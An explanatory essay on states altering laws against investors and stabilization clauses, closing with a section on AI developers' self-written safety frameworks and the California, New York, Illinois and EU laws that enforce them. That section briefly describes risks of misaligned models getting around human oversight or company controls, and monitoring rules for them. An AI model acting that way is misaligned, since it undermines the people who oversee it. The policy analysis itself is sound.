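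The distinction between ending the contract and avoiding arbitration seems right. Stran wanted to recover its expenses, not a refinery's profits, so Greece could pay the award without carrying out the contract the junta had made. An argument that the contract was invalid from the start might have been harder to answer, but Greece had relied on that same contract when it sent the dispute to arbitration.

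### How Greece came to pay

The court ordered Greece to pay the three sums in the award and £125,000 in costs. It also ordered 6% simple interest on the three sums from February 1984, which increased them by about 65%. It did not revive the award or strike down Article 12.

Greece missed the March 9, 1995, payment deadline. It told the Committee of Ministers, in which member governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, that it could not pay at once because of the size of the sum and the state of the economy. In *Case of Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis against Greece* (1996), the committee rejected Greece's proposed payment terms and urged it to pay without delay. That September the committee's chairman wrote to the Greek foreign minister about the credibility of the whole system. *Case of Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis against Greece* (1997) records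 that Greece transferred $30.9 million on January 17, 1997, including compensation for the delay. Stran's side confirmed that this fully satisfied the judgment.

The committee could not seize Greek assets, so it relied on Greece's concern for its standing among the other members. That concern was enough to make Greece comply, although it took 22 months.

The case also influenced some Greek judges. The Greek Government's *Implementation by Greece of the Judgments of the European Court* (1998) lists three later rulings in which Greek courts found it unconstitutional for parliament to interfere in court cases. In one of them, from 1996, the Athens Court of Appeal treated the *Stran* judgment as conclusive. But Greece lost another case about legislative interference, *Papageorgiou*, at Strasbourg in 1997.

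### The compelling-grounds test, and a case France lost

In *Stran*, the European Court of Human Rights stated that a legislature may not interfere with the courts to influence how they decide a dispute, and it gave no exception. Later judgments allowed an exception. Under *Case of Zielinski and Pradal & Gonzalez and Others v. France* (1999), a legislature may pass retroactive civil laws, but it may try to influence a pending case only on "compelling grounds of the general interest".

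*Zielinski* concerned a pay supplement. In 1953, social security offices in Alsace and Moselle agreed with trade unions to pay their staff a monthly allowance of 12 "points" on the national pay scale, because the region's special local law was complicated to apply. After changes to the scale, the offices cut the allowance to six points in 1963 and 3.95 in 1974. Staff eventually sued for the difference.

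French appeal courts disagreed about the claims. The court in Metz ruled for the staff, but the one in Colmar held that 3.95 points had become established practice. The Court of Cassation had meanwhile told a third appeal court, in Besançon, to settle the question for 136 employees. In October 1993 the Besançon court rejected the offices' method and tied the allowance to the minimum wage. At January 1990 rates, this raised the allowance from about 153 francs a month to 342.

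Within weeks the government added an amendment to a bill on public health and social welfare that set the allowance at 3.95 points from December 1983 onward, except for people who already had a final judgment. France's Constitutional Council approved the law in January 1994, and the Court of Cassation then applied it against the staff.

France told the Strasbourg court that the law had ended conflicting rulings and protected the finances of the social security system. About 5,000 of the roughly 9,000 employees who received the allowance had sued, and the government estimated the cost at 350 million francs if their claims generally succeeded. The court found neither reason compelling. It reasoned that appeal courts often disagree and that the Court of Cassation exists to resolve such conflicts. The government had not compared the 350 million francs with the social security offices' total staff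 or health costs, and the judges said that financial risk alone could not justify parliament taking over the dispute.

France also denied that the state was really a party, since the offices were private bodies. But ministries supervised the offices, and state officials had routinely joined the lawsuits on their side.

The exception for final judgments did not save the law either. The Strasbourg test can therefore help people who have won only in the early stages of a case, whereas the US rule on pending cases protects little more than final judgments.

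### A case that Belgium won

In *Vegotex International S.A. v. Belgium* (2022), Belgium successfully defended a retroactive tax law before the European Court of Human Rights. In 1995 the tax authorities had corrected Vegotex's tax return and added a penalty, which the company disputed. In October 2000 they sent it a demand for payment, which under their usual practice restarted the time limit for collecting a tax debt.

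Two years later Belgium's Court of Cassation ruled that such a demand did not restart the limitation period if the taxpayer disputed the whole debt. Vegotex, whose appeal was still pending, could then argue that its debt had expired. In July 2004 parliament restored the old practice for both pending and new cases, and Vegotex lost.

The Strasbourg court upheld the law by 10 votes to 7. It again refused to treat the state's financial interest as enough, particularly since the 2002 ruling had affected relatively few cases. But it accepted three other reasons together:

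- Parliament wanted to fight large-scale tax fraud, even though Vegotex's own case did not involve any.
- The 2002 ruling favored taxpayers who had held out over those who had paid.
- The law restored a settled practice that most lower courts had accepted.

When Vegotex went to court in 2000, it could not have expected its debt to expire, because the ruling that made this argument possible came later. The majority called the ruling a "windfall".

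In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (Spano, Kjølbro and colleagues, 2022), the seven dissenters wrote that the majority had not applied the court's existing case law. According to a critique on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2023), the judges had also examined the law less strictly than their own test requires. The criticism has some force, because France, too, had restored a long-standing practice, and almost any government that reverses an unwelcome ruling can say it is restoring legal certainty.

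The cases still differ. Most of the French courts that had examined the facts had sided with the staff, while most lower courts in Belgium had accepted the tax authorities' practice. The French law overrode an agreement between employers and unions, whereas the Belgian law restored a procedural rule in use when Vegotex sued. *Vegotex* may be a weak precedent for ordinary civil disputes, since Article 6 applied only because of the tax penalty, and the court applies its guarantees less strictly to such penalties. Greece would probably have lost under either approach, because the lower courts had consistently upheld Stran's award.

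### Yukos and Russia's refusal to pay

Russia gave itself a domestic legal basis for refusing to carry out a judgment of the Strasbourg court, so it did not need to change the law in a pending case to avoid the judgment.

Russian authorities broke up Yukos, once the country's largest private oil company, in the mid-2000s. In *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights awarded Yukos's shareholders about €1.9 billion, and the ruling became final that December. Russia's justice minister called it "baseless" but said the country had to accept it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Justice Ministry Says Will Abide by ECHR Ruling on Yukos* (2014).

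A year later Russia passed a law that let the president or government ask the Constitutional Court whether a ruling by an international human rights body contradicted the Russian constitution. If the court found a contradiction, officials could take no steps to carry out the ruling unless Russia amended its constitution, and the victims would get no compensation. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group notes that no other member of the Council of Europe had given a national court this power. The Constitutional Court had laid the basis for the law in a July 2015 decision. I-CONnect's *Russia's Constitutional Court Declares Judgment of the European Court "Impossible" to Enforce* reports that many people saw the Yukos award as the real reason for that decision.

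The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in March 2016 that the law was incompatible with Russia's international obligations (Council of Europe, *Russian law on Constitutional Court incompatible with international obligations, must be amended*, 2016). This follows from the rule that a state may not use its internal law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Russia used the new power anyway, first in April 2016 in a case about prisoners' voting rights and then in January 2017 against the Yukos award. In 2020 it wrote the principle into its constitution.

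These measures did not change what Russia owed under the Convention, but they meant that a Russian court would not order the government to pay. Greece had also delayed payment, but it never denied that it had to pay Stran.

### What Russia still owes after leaving

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on March 16, 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. A state that leaves remains responsible for what it did while it was a member. Russia must therefore still comply with judgments about events up to September 16, 2022, including judgments the court delivers after that date.

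*How to ensure the implementation of judgments of the European Court*, a 2026 report by Tony Vaughan, a British member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes a Russian law of June 2022. Under that law, Russia would not enforce any judgment that became final after March 15, 2022. It would pay compensation under earlier judgments only until January 1, 2023, in rubles and into Russian bank accounts. Russia now owes about €3.39 billion, including interest, of which €2.71 billion is for the Yukos award.

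Russia's departure has also reduced the number of future judgments. On September 3, 2026, the court dropped all remaining individual applications about events inside Russia's recognized borders. About 5,700 applications against Russia are still pending, many about the war in Ukraine. Russians who complained of abuses at home before September 2022 and were still waiting for a judgment will not get one from this court, even though the Convention bound Russia at the time.

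People who have judgments can try to collect abroad, but they are unlikely to succeed. Three Russians living in Lithuania asked its courts to enforce judgments against Russia, and an appeal judge dismissed their application in February 2024. The judge held that Lithuanian law gave the courts no power to enforce the judgments and that the Convention left supervision to the Committee of Ministers. Vaughan knows of no other attempt. State immunity, which generally protects a country's property from foreign courts, would also be an obstacle.

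Western countries have frozen about €260 billion of Russian central bank assets, far more than the court's awards. Vaughan proposes using Russian state assets to pay future awards to Ukraine in its own cases against Russia. For other claimants, Vaughan proposes only a study of where national law already allows enforcement and a request that governments make it possible elsewhere. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly unanimously backed these proposals on September 9, 2026. Under this plan, the Yukos shareholders would still have to persuade a national court to enforce their human rights award.

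Former Yukos shareholders have made more progress with separate arbitration awards from The Hague, now worth more than $65 billion with interest. On March 2, 2026, London's High Court ruled that they could seek to enforce those awards against Russian state assets in Britain, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). Courts in many countries have an established procedure for enforcing foreign arbitral awards, but the Lithuanian judge could find none for a Strasbourg judgment.

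## Investment contracts that fix the law on the day of signing

Stran had to persuade a human rights court that Greece should not have changed the law while the company's case was under way. Some investors try to protect themselves in advance with a stabilization clause, a contract term in which a state promises either not to apply later changes in its law to the investor or to compensate the investor for the cost of those changes.

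Oil and mining companies have the most reason to ask for a stabilization clause, because they spend heavily before they earn anything and cannot move a mine if taxes rise. A government that needs the investment may offer good terms, then have less reason to keep them once the company has built the mine. The clause lets the company take the government to arbitration if it goes back on those terms.

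### Three kinds of clause

A freezing clause applies the law as it stood on a stated date. An overriding clause lets new laws apply unless they conflict with the contract, in which case the contract prevails. An economic balance clause lets every new law apply but requires the state to restore the investor's position, for example through a payment, a lower royalty or a longer contract. Many contracts combine these clauses.

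Suppose a mine earns a profit of 100 a year, and its contract states the 30% tax rate in force at signing. Parliament later raises the rate to 40%.

| Clause | Tax paid | Compensation | Investor keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Freezing | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Overriding | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Economic balance | 40 | 10 | 70 |

The investor ends up with 70 under any of the three clauses, but a balance clause is harder to use. The mine has to pay the 40 first and then negotiate or go to arbitration to recover the 10, and some balance clauses cover only large losses. If the state also taxes the compensation at 40%, a payment of 10 leaves the mine with only 6, so it would need about 16.7 to get back to 70.

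The three clauses differ more when the new law has nothing to do with tax. Suppose parliament orders every mine to install dust filters costing 5 a year, and the contract does not mention filters. Under a broad freezing clause, the mine does not have to install them. Under an overriding clause, it must install them at its own expense. Under a balance clause, it must install them, but the state pays.

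### Libya and Congo break their promises

Libya nationalized the holdings of two US oil companies in 1973 and 1974. The companies' 14 concessions, granted between 1955 and 1968, contained a clause that barred either side from changing the companies' contractual rights without the other's consent. The clause also required the concessions to be interpreted under the petroleum law and regulations in force when the parties added that part of the clause, and it prevented later regulations from reducing the companies' rights unless they agreed.

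The sole arbitrator, French law professor René-Jean Dupuy, ruled for the companies in January 1977. Libya had refused to take part, but it sent a memorandum objecting that nationalization was an act of sovereignty. Dupuy accepted that Libya had a sovereign right to nationalize, but reasoned that a state also exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise. Libya could still nationalize other companies, but it could not use its decrees against these two while the promise lasted. The contracts also applied Libyan law only where it agreed with international law, so Libya could not make the decrees lawful just by changing its own law.

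Dupuy ordered Libya to perform the contracts. *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic*, a summary by the International Council for Commercial Arbitration, notes that he did not consider full restitution impossible. But the companies never got their concessions back, and later that year they settled for $152 million worth of Libyan crude oil. Arbitrators in two other cases about Libya's nationalizations, brought by BP and the US company Liamco, awarded damages instead of restitution. Dupuy's order may have improved the companies' bargaining position, but no one could force Libya to let them resume drilling.

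The promise in *AGIP v. Congo* (1979) was narrower and more recent. Congo nationalized its fuel distribution companies in January 1974 but spared the local subsidiary of AGIP, the Italian state oil company. AGIP agreed to sell the government half the shares, and the government promised that the subsidiary would remain a private company and that changes in company law would not affect its structure. Congo nationalized the subsidiary anyway in April 1975.

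Congolese law, supplemented where necessary by international law, governed the contract. The three arbitrators, one of them Dupuy, ruled that the nationalization broke the government's promises. They reasoned, much as in the Libyan case, that Congo had kept its power to legislate for everyone else but could not apply the new measure to a company it had promised to exempt. AGIP sought money rather than the return of the business, and the arbitrators awarded it damages.

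Both tribunals rejected the idea that a state gives up its sovereignty by accepting a stabilization clause. They treated a breach as a reason for the state to pay or restore what it took, much as they would for any other broken contract. The *AGIP* case was easier because the government had made a specific promise to one company and broken it 15 months later.

### Why the Aminoil tribunal read its clause narrowly

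The American Independent Oil Company, or Aminoil, received a 60-year Kuwaiti concession on June 28, 1948, according to Trans-Lex's extract of the 1982 award. With limited exceptions, Kuwait's ruler promised not to annul it by legislation, administrative measures or "any other act whatever". Both sides had to agree to any change in its terms. In September 1977, Kuwait ended the concession by decree, took over Aminoil's assets and offered fair compensation.

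Two of the three arbitrators held that the clause did not forbid nationalization. The clause did not mention it, and they thought a state could give up such an important power only expressly and for a fairly short time. They were unwilling to infer that Kuwait had given it up for 60 years.

The arbitrators also relied on how the contract had changed. Since 1948, Aminoil had accepted higher payments and more government control as oil-producing countries gained bargaining power. The arbitrators concluded that the concession had gradually lost its original, near-absolute character, but that the clause still protected Aminoil against confiscation, meaning a takeover without proper compensation.

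The third arbitrator, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, agreed with the award but not with this reading. He thought that the clause plainly forbade Kuwait to end the concession early, and that paying compensation did not change that. He was probably right about the wording, since a decree that ends a concession is hard to exclude from "any other act whatever". The majority had a better argument about the length of the promise, because few governments in 1948 could have predicted what oil would be worth to their countries in 2008.

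Kuwait lawfully kept the oil field but had to pay Aminoil for it. The tribunal valued the company's claim at $83 million as of 1977, after deducting what Aminoil owed Kuwait and taking into account the reasonable rate of return the company could have expected. It then added 7.5% a year for interest and 10% for inflation, which brought the total to about $179.8 million.

The decision is hard to reconcile with Dupuy's, because the Libyan clause did not mention nationalization either and those concessions were also meant to last for decades. An investor who wants protection against nationalization should therefore have the contract mention nationalization explicitly and accept a shorter period of protection.

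### A Peruvian copper mine and the meaning of "project"

Peru offers stability agreements under its mining law. In the 1990s, a company could get 15 years of stable taxes and regulation if it invested at least $20 million in a new operation or $50 million in an existing one. In February 1998, the company that owns the Cerro Verde copper mine, near Arequipa, signed such an agreement with the government. Under the agreement, the rules in force on May 6, 1996 would apply to the company from 1999 through 2013, and new rules would not affect it "in any way". The investment was a $237 million expansion of the mine's leaching plant, which dissolves copper out of ore.

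In June 2004, Peru's Congress introduced a royalty of 1% to 3% of a mine's revenue. That October, Cerro Verde's board approved an $850 million concentrator, a plant that processes a different kind of ore into a different product. The tax authority later charged royalties on ore processed there from October 2006. *Freeport sues Peru Gov’t over royalty payments*, a Mining.com article, puts the royalties claimed for 2006–2011 at 1.1 billion soles, or about $320 million.

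The mine's majority owner, the US company Freeport-McMoRan, brought an arbitration under the US–Peru trade agreement at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The two sides agreed that Peruvian law governed the contract claim, so an outside tribunal had to interpret Peru's mining law. The tribunal held that an earlier ruling by Peru's Supreme Court on the 2008 royalties did not bind it.

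The main question in *Freeport-McMoran Inc. v. Republic of Peru* (ICSID, 2024) was how much of the mine the agreement covered. Freeport argued that it protected all investments in the mining concession, while Peru argued that it protected only the expansion described in the company's 1996 feasibility study. Two of the three arbitrators agreed with Peru.

Their strongest evidence was the contract, which referred repeatedly to the "leaching project" and never to a concentrator. One of the company's own witnesses called that wording "the elephant in the room". The company's conduct also counted against it. In mid-2004 it had told the mining ministry that it needed certainty before investing more than $800 million, and had asked for an addendum to the agreement, which it never received.

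Freeport said that María Chappuis, the head of the ministry's mining directorate, had assured the company that expanding its processing permit would be enough, but neither side had a written record of the assurance. When the company asked Chappuis whether to submit a written request, she answered, "I think not." The tribunal added that she had no power to change the agreement and that the company knew the vice-minister disagreed with her. The company also knew how to get a written answer, since it had meanwhile obtained written approval to reinvest profits from the leaching project tax-free in the concentrator.

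The tribunal was less convincing about the mining law. It relied on a sentence that limits the benefit "exclusively" to the activities of the company "in whose favor the investment is made". That could just mean that no other company gets the benefit. The tribunal also refused to interpret the old law in light of a 2014 amendment, then cited the government's explanation of that amendment to support its own reading. By 2014, Peru had been disputing this question with Cerro Verde for five years.

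Guido Tawil, the arbitrator Freeport appointed, dissented. He thought the agreement covered the whole mining unit, and that the law was at least unclear enough that Peru should have waived penalties and interest. The second argument seems stronger, because a company that misreads an ambiguous law doesn't necessarily deserve a penalty.

Freeport claimed $942.4 million, which included later taxes, penalties and interest. Peru's expert estimated that Freeport could recover at most $288.1 million for breach of the agreement. The tribunal awarded nothing. Each side paid its own costs, which were $32.1 million for Freeport and $7.0 million for Peru.

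The company lost even on some taxes charged to the leaching plant, which everyone agreed was protected. The majority accepted that the tax authority could apply newer rules to that plant because the company had not kept separate accounts for the two plants. An investor may therefore need to show which income and equipment belong to the protected project, as well as which law applies to it.

The dispute has continued since the award. In September 2024, Freeport applied to annul part of it, which ICSID allows only on narrow grounds such as a serious procedural failure. In March 2026, Peru filed its *Request for Interpretation of the Award* (2026), seeking clarification of one point on which the two sides disagreed. ICSID's *Decision on the Respondent's Request for the Suspension of the Proceeding* (2026) suspended the annulment case in April until that request is decided. Peru filed its *Reply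 on the Application for Interpretation of the Award* (2026) in June. A Dutch company that owns 21% of the mine has brought a separate case over the same royalties, according to *SMM Cerro v. Peru*, an entry in the investment dispute database of UNCTAD, the UN trade agency.

### Do these clauses tie the hands of later governments?

A stabilization clause lets today's government limit what voters can get from the next one, including on taxes. In November 2003, for example, Peru's mining minister told Congress that a proposed royalty would not in practice apply to the biggest companies, because they had stability agreements. The following April, a congressman, Javier Diez Canseco, called many of the agreements a "questionable legacy" of Alberto Fujimori, the authoritarian president of the 1990s, and wanted to renegotiate them. Greece had made a similar complaint about contracts signed by its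 junta.

The objection is more serious for laws that protect people. If a government has to exempt a mine from a new safety rule, the miners bear the risk. If it has to pay the mine to comply, a poor country may decide that it cannot afford the rule. Either prospect might keep the government from proposing the rule at all.

Andrea Shemberg reviewed nearly 90 contracts and model contracts in *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008), a study for the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector lender) and the UN's special representative on business and human rights. Contracts from developing countries were much more likely than those from wealthy OECD countries to exempt investors from new environmental and social laws, or to compensate them for complying. The broadest freezing clauses were most common in sub-Saharan Africa.

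The study is good evidence that many governments had signed broad promises, but the text of a contract cannot show how often a government later abandoned a law for fear of a claim. Many investment contracts are also secret, so Shemberg could not draw a random sample.

Defenders of stabilization clauses reply that the parties can limit them by time and subject. For example, a clause can fix the income tax rate for 15 years but let the state change its safety, labor and environmental laws. The companies behind the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline, which runs from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey, accepted a limit of this kind after signing their contracts. Amnesty International had criticized the contracts' compensation clauses, and in 2003 the companies promised not to use those clauses against human rights, health, safety or environmental rules that met international standards.

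This works well for taxes. The investor gets a predictable rate while it recovers its costs, and the state knows roughly what it is giving up and when the promise ends. Peru also raised more money from protected companies by agreement. In 2011 it created a special mining contribution for companies with stability agreements, and Cerro Verde signed up in February 2012.

A clause that freezes safety or pollution rules, even briefly, is much harder to justify because the people at risk did not sign the contract. A government can give up some of its future tax revenue to an investor, but it should not bargain with the health of the investor's workers or neighbors. An investor who fears that officials will use safety rules as a pretext can ask for a narrower promise that new rules will apply equally to every company in the industry.

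## AI developers bound by safety frameworks they write themselves

Since January 1, 2026, California has required each of the largest AI developers to follow its own safety framework, meaning its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The developer writes those rules and can revise them without anyone's consent, unlike a state bound by a stabilization clause, which cannot change the rules on an investor. An official or judge who enforces a framework has much the same problem as a binational panel reviewing a US duty, because the party under review controls the text.

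### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

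OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and what to do about it, in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a report on the planned safeguards and how well they work.
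4. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how much judgment applying such a framework involves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to reach the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. It only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles, and scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability because it could not rule that out, though it did not consider the three results proof. A less cautious company could have read the same framework and scores differently.

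A company can also revise its framework with only a management decision, which is much easier than amending a statute. In this respect a framework is closer to Commerce's methods for calculating dumping, which the agency can replace without a vote in Congress.

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. Tests become too easy, and models develop abilities nobody planned for. Freezing a framework in 2023 would have preserved its promises but prevented developers from correcting its mistakes.

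### What three developers changed

OpenAI's revision of April 15, 2025 loosened some rules and tightened others. The original framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as a risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review by the blogger Zvi, quotes that framework's Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. Version 2 states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI said that it would instead handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

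Zvi found OpenAI's argument for dropping the category unpersuasive. The argument is consistent with the new criteria, which require harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, because political manipulation often works slowly. But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision, so they provide little independent support for the decision.

The same revision added safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, for cases where OpenAI uses them heavily inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, called this much better than the old version, but objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework was not "much of a commitment".

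Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards without another revision if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

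OpenAI made these changes ten months before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, so there is little reason to think it wrote the cybersecurity rules to fit a test result it already had.

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 14, 2025, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that approach. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and rules for outside review of those reports.

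The revision loosened Anthropic's promise to stop while requiring the company to disclose more. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy, not as a response to one model's test results. The company said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. But GovAI noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

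GovAI is right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little, but the old wording had a purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who helped METR develop the idea of these frameworks explains that they were meant to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that has said it cannot safely train its next model without a certain protection has a strong reason to build that protection. The reason is weaker if the company can revise the rule when the protection isn't ready.

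Anthropic has kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8. Frequent updates can keep a policy accurate, but anyone checking Anthropic's conduct on a given day has to find out which version applied.

Google DeepMind mostly tightened its rules between *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 22, 2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 17, 2026). Both center on identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 raised the minimum security for models with a risk of misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups. It also merged the sections on misalignment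 and AI research and added a section on governance. The reviewer thought the new version was an improvement overall, but found the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its safety framework, dated between May 2024 and April 2026. The dates alone don't show whether a test result prompted any of the changes.

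### What the law requires

Until 2026, a US developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked damage to its reputation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the framework enforceable. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

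New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date.

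| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed |
| What it must do after a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Much the same as in California | Same as in California | Explain the change in a log and give the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
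| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois copied New York's penalties. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the offenses. Law firms disagree about which requirement starts in January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the framework duty does not start until then, while Davis Wright Tremaine gives that date for the law's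 independent audits.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that only just meets California's revenue test, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million.

### Can officials reject a bad revision?

The state laws mostly regulate how a developer changes its framework. They list subjects that the framework must cover, but let the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. The Illinois bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a framework to address risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer would break the law by deleting this subject from its framework, but probably not by keeping it and adopting weaker safeguards.

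Suppose a framework requires staff to monitor a model around the clock once it passes a hacking test. A model passes, and the developer decides the monitoring costs too much. It changes the rule to one check a week, publishes the new text and its real reason, and checks the model every week. The developer appears to have broken none of the three state laws. If it had stopped the constant monitoring before changing the rule, the attorney general could sue over that lapse, but not over the weaker rule.

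The attorney general could also sue if the published reason were false. All three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about a developer's safety practices, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that cut monitoring to save money could therefore be sued for claiming that it had found a better method, but the laws are much less effective against a developer that honestly gives a bad reason.

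The 30-day deadline also starts when the change is made, so a developer could weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its justification almost a month later. The USMCA, by contrast, requires notice before a country enacts an amendment. However, California separately requires a report on a new model's risks by the time of release, which may reveal some changes earlier.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No developer could have revised that outside standard. The final law follows California's approach instead.

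The EU has an outside standard, because a developer must adequately reduce systemic risks whatever its framework requires. The AI Office could therefore object to the weekly checks even if the developer had explained them honestly and on time. Of the four sets of rules, only the EU's clearly allow officials to review the substance of a revision. But the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so it has had little time to show how closely it will review revisions.

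### The first public allegation

After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first public claim that a developer had broken its framework under SB 53. The group alleged that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity without adopting the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

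One row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions autonomy in its column on risks but not in its column on safeguards. The risks column describes how a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment".

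OpenAI interpreted its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them because the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of OpenAI's own experts. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

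OpenAI's reading has some basis, since it makes sense to match a safeguard to the risk beside it, but the Midas Project's fits the words better. The 2025 critique of the new framework also treated cybersecurity as the category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one argument OpenAI can use to show its safeguards are sufficient, which suggests OpenAI should have made this argument in a safeguards report rather than using it to avoid the requirement.

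The requirement covers only large-scale use inside the company, so The Midas Project would still have to show that OpenAI had used the model that way. OpenAI's public statements about autonomy did not settle whether it had.

Governments have tried similar clarifications, as Greece did in Stran's case and the United States did over its backdated duties on Chinese goods. A US appeals court rejected the US clarification because a legislature may change a law but may not tell judges what the old version meant. A California judge would have good reason to treat OpenAI's clarification the same way. OpenAI could change the requirement for later models, but it should not be able to use its safety report to determine what its April 2025 framework required.

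California never publicly tested the argument. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and tell the truth about it.

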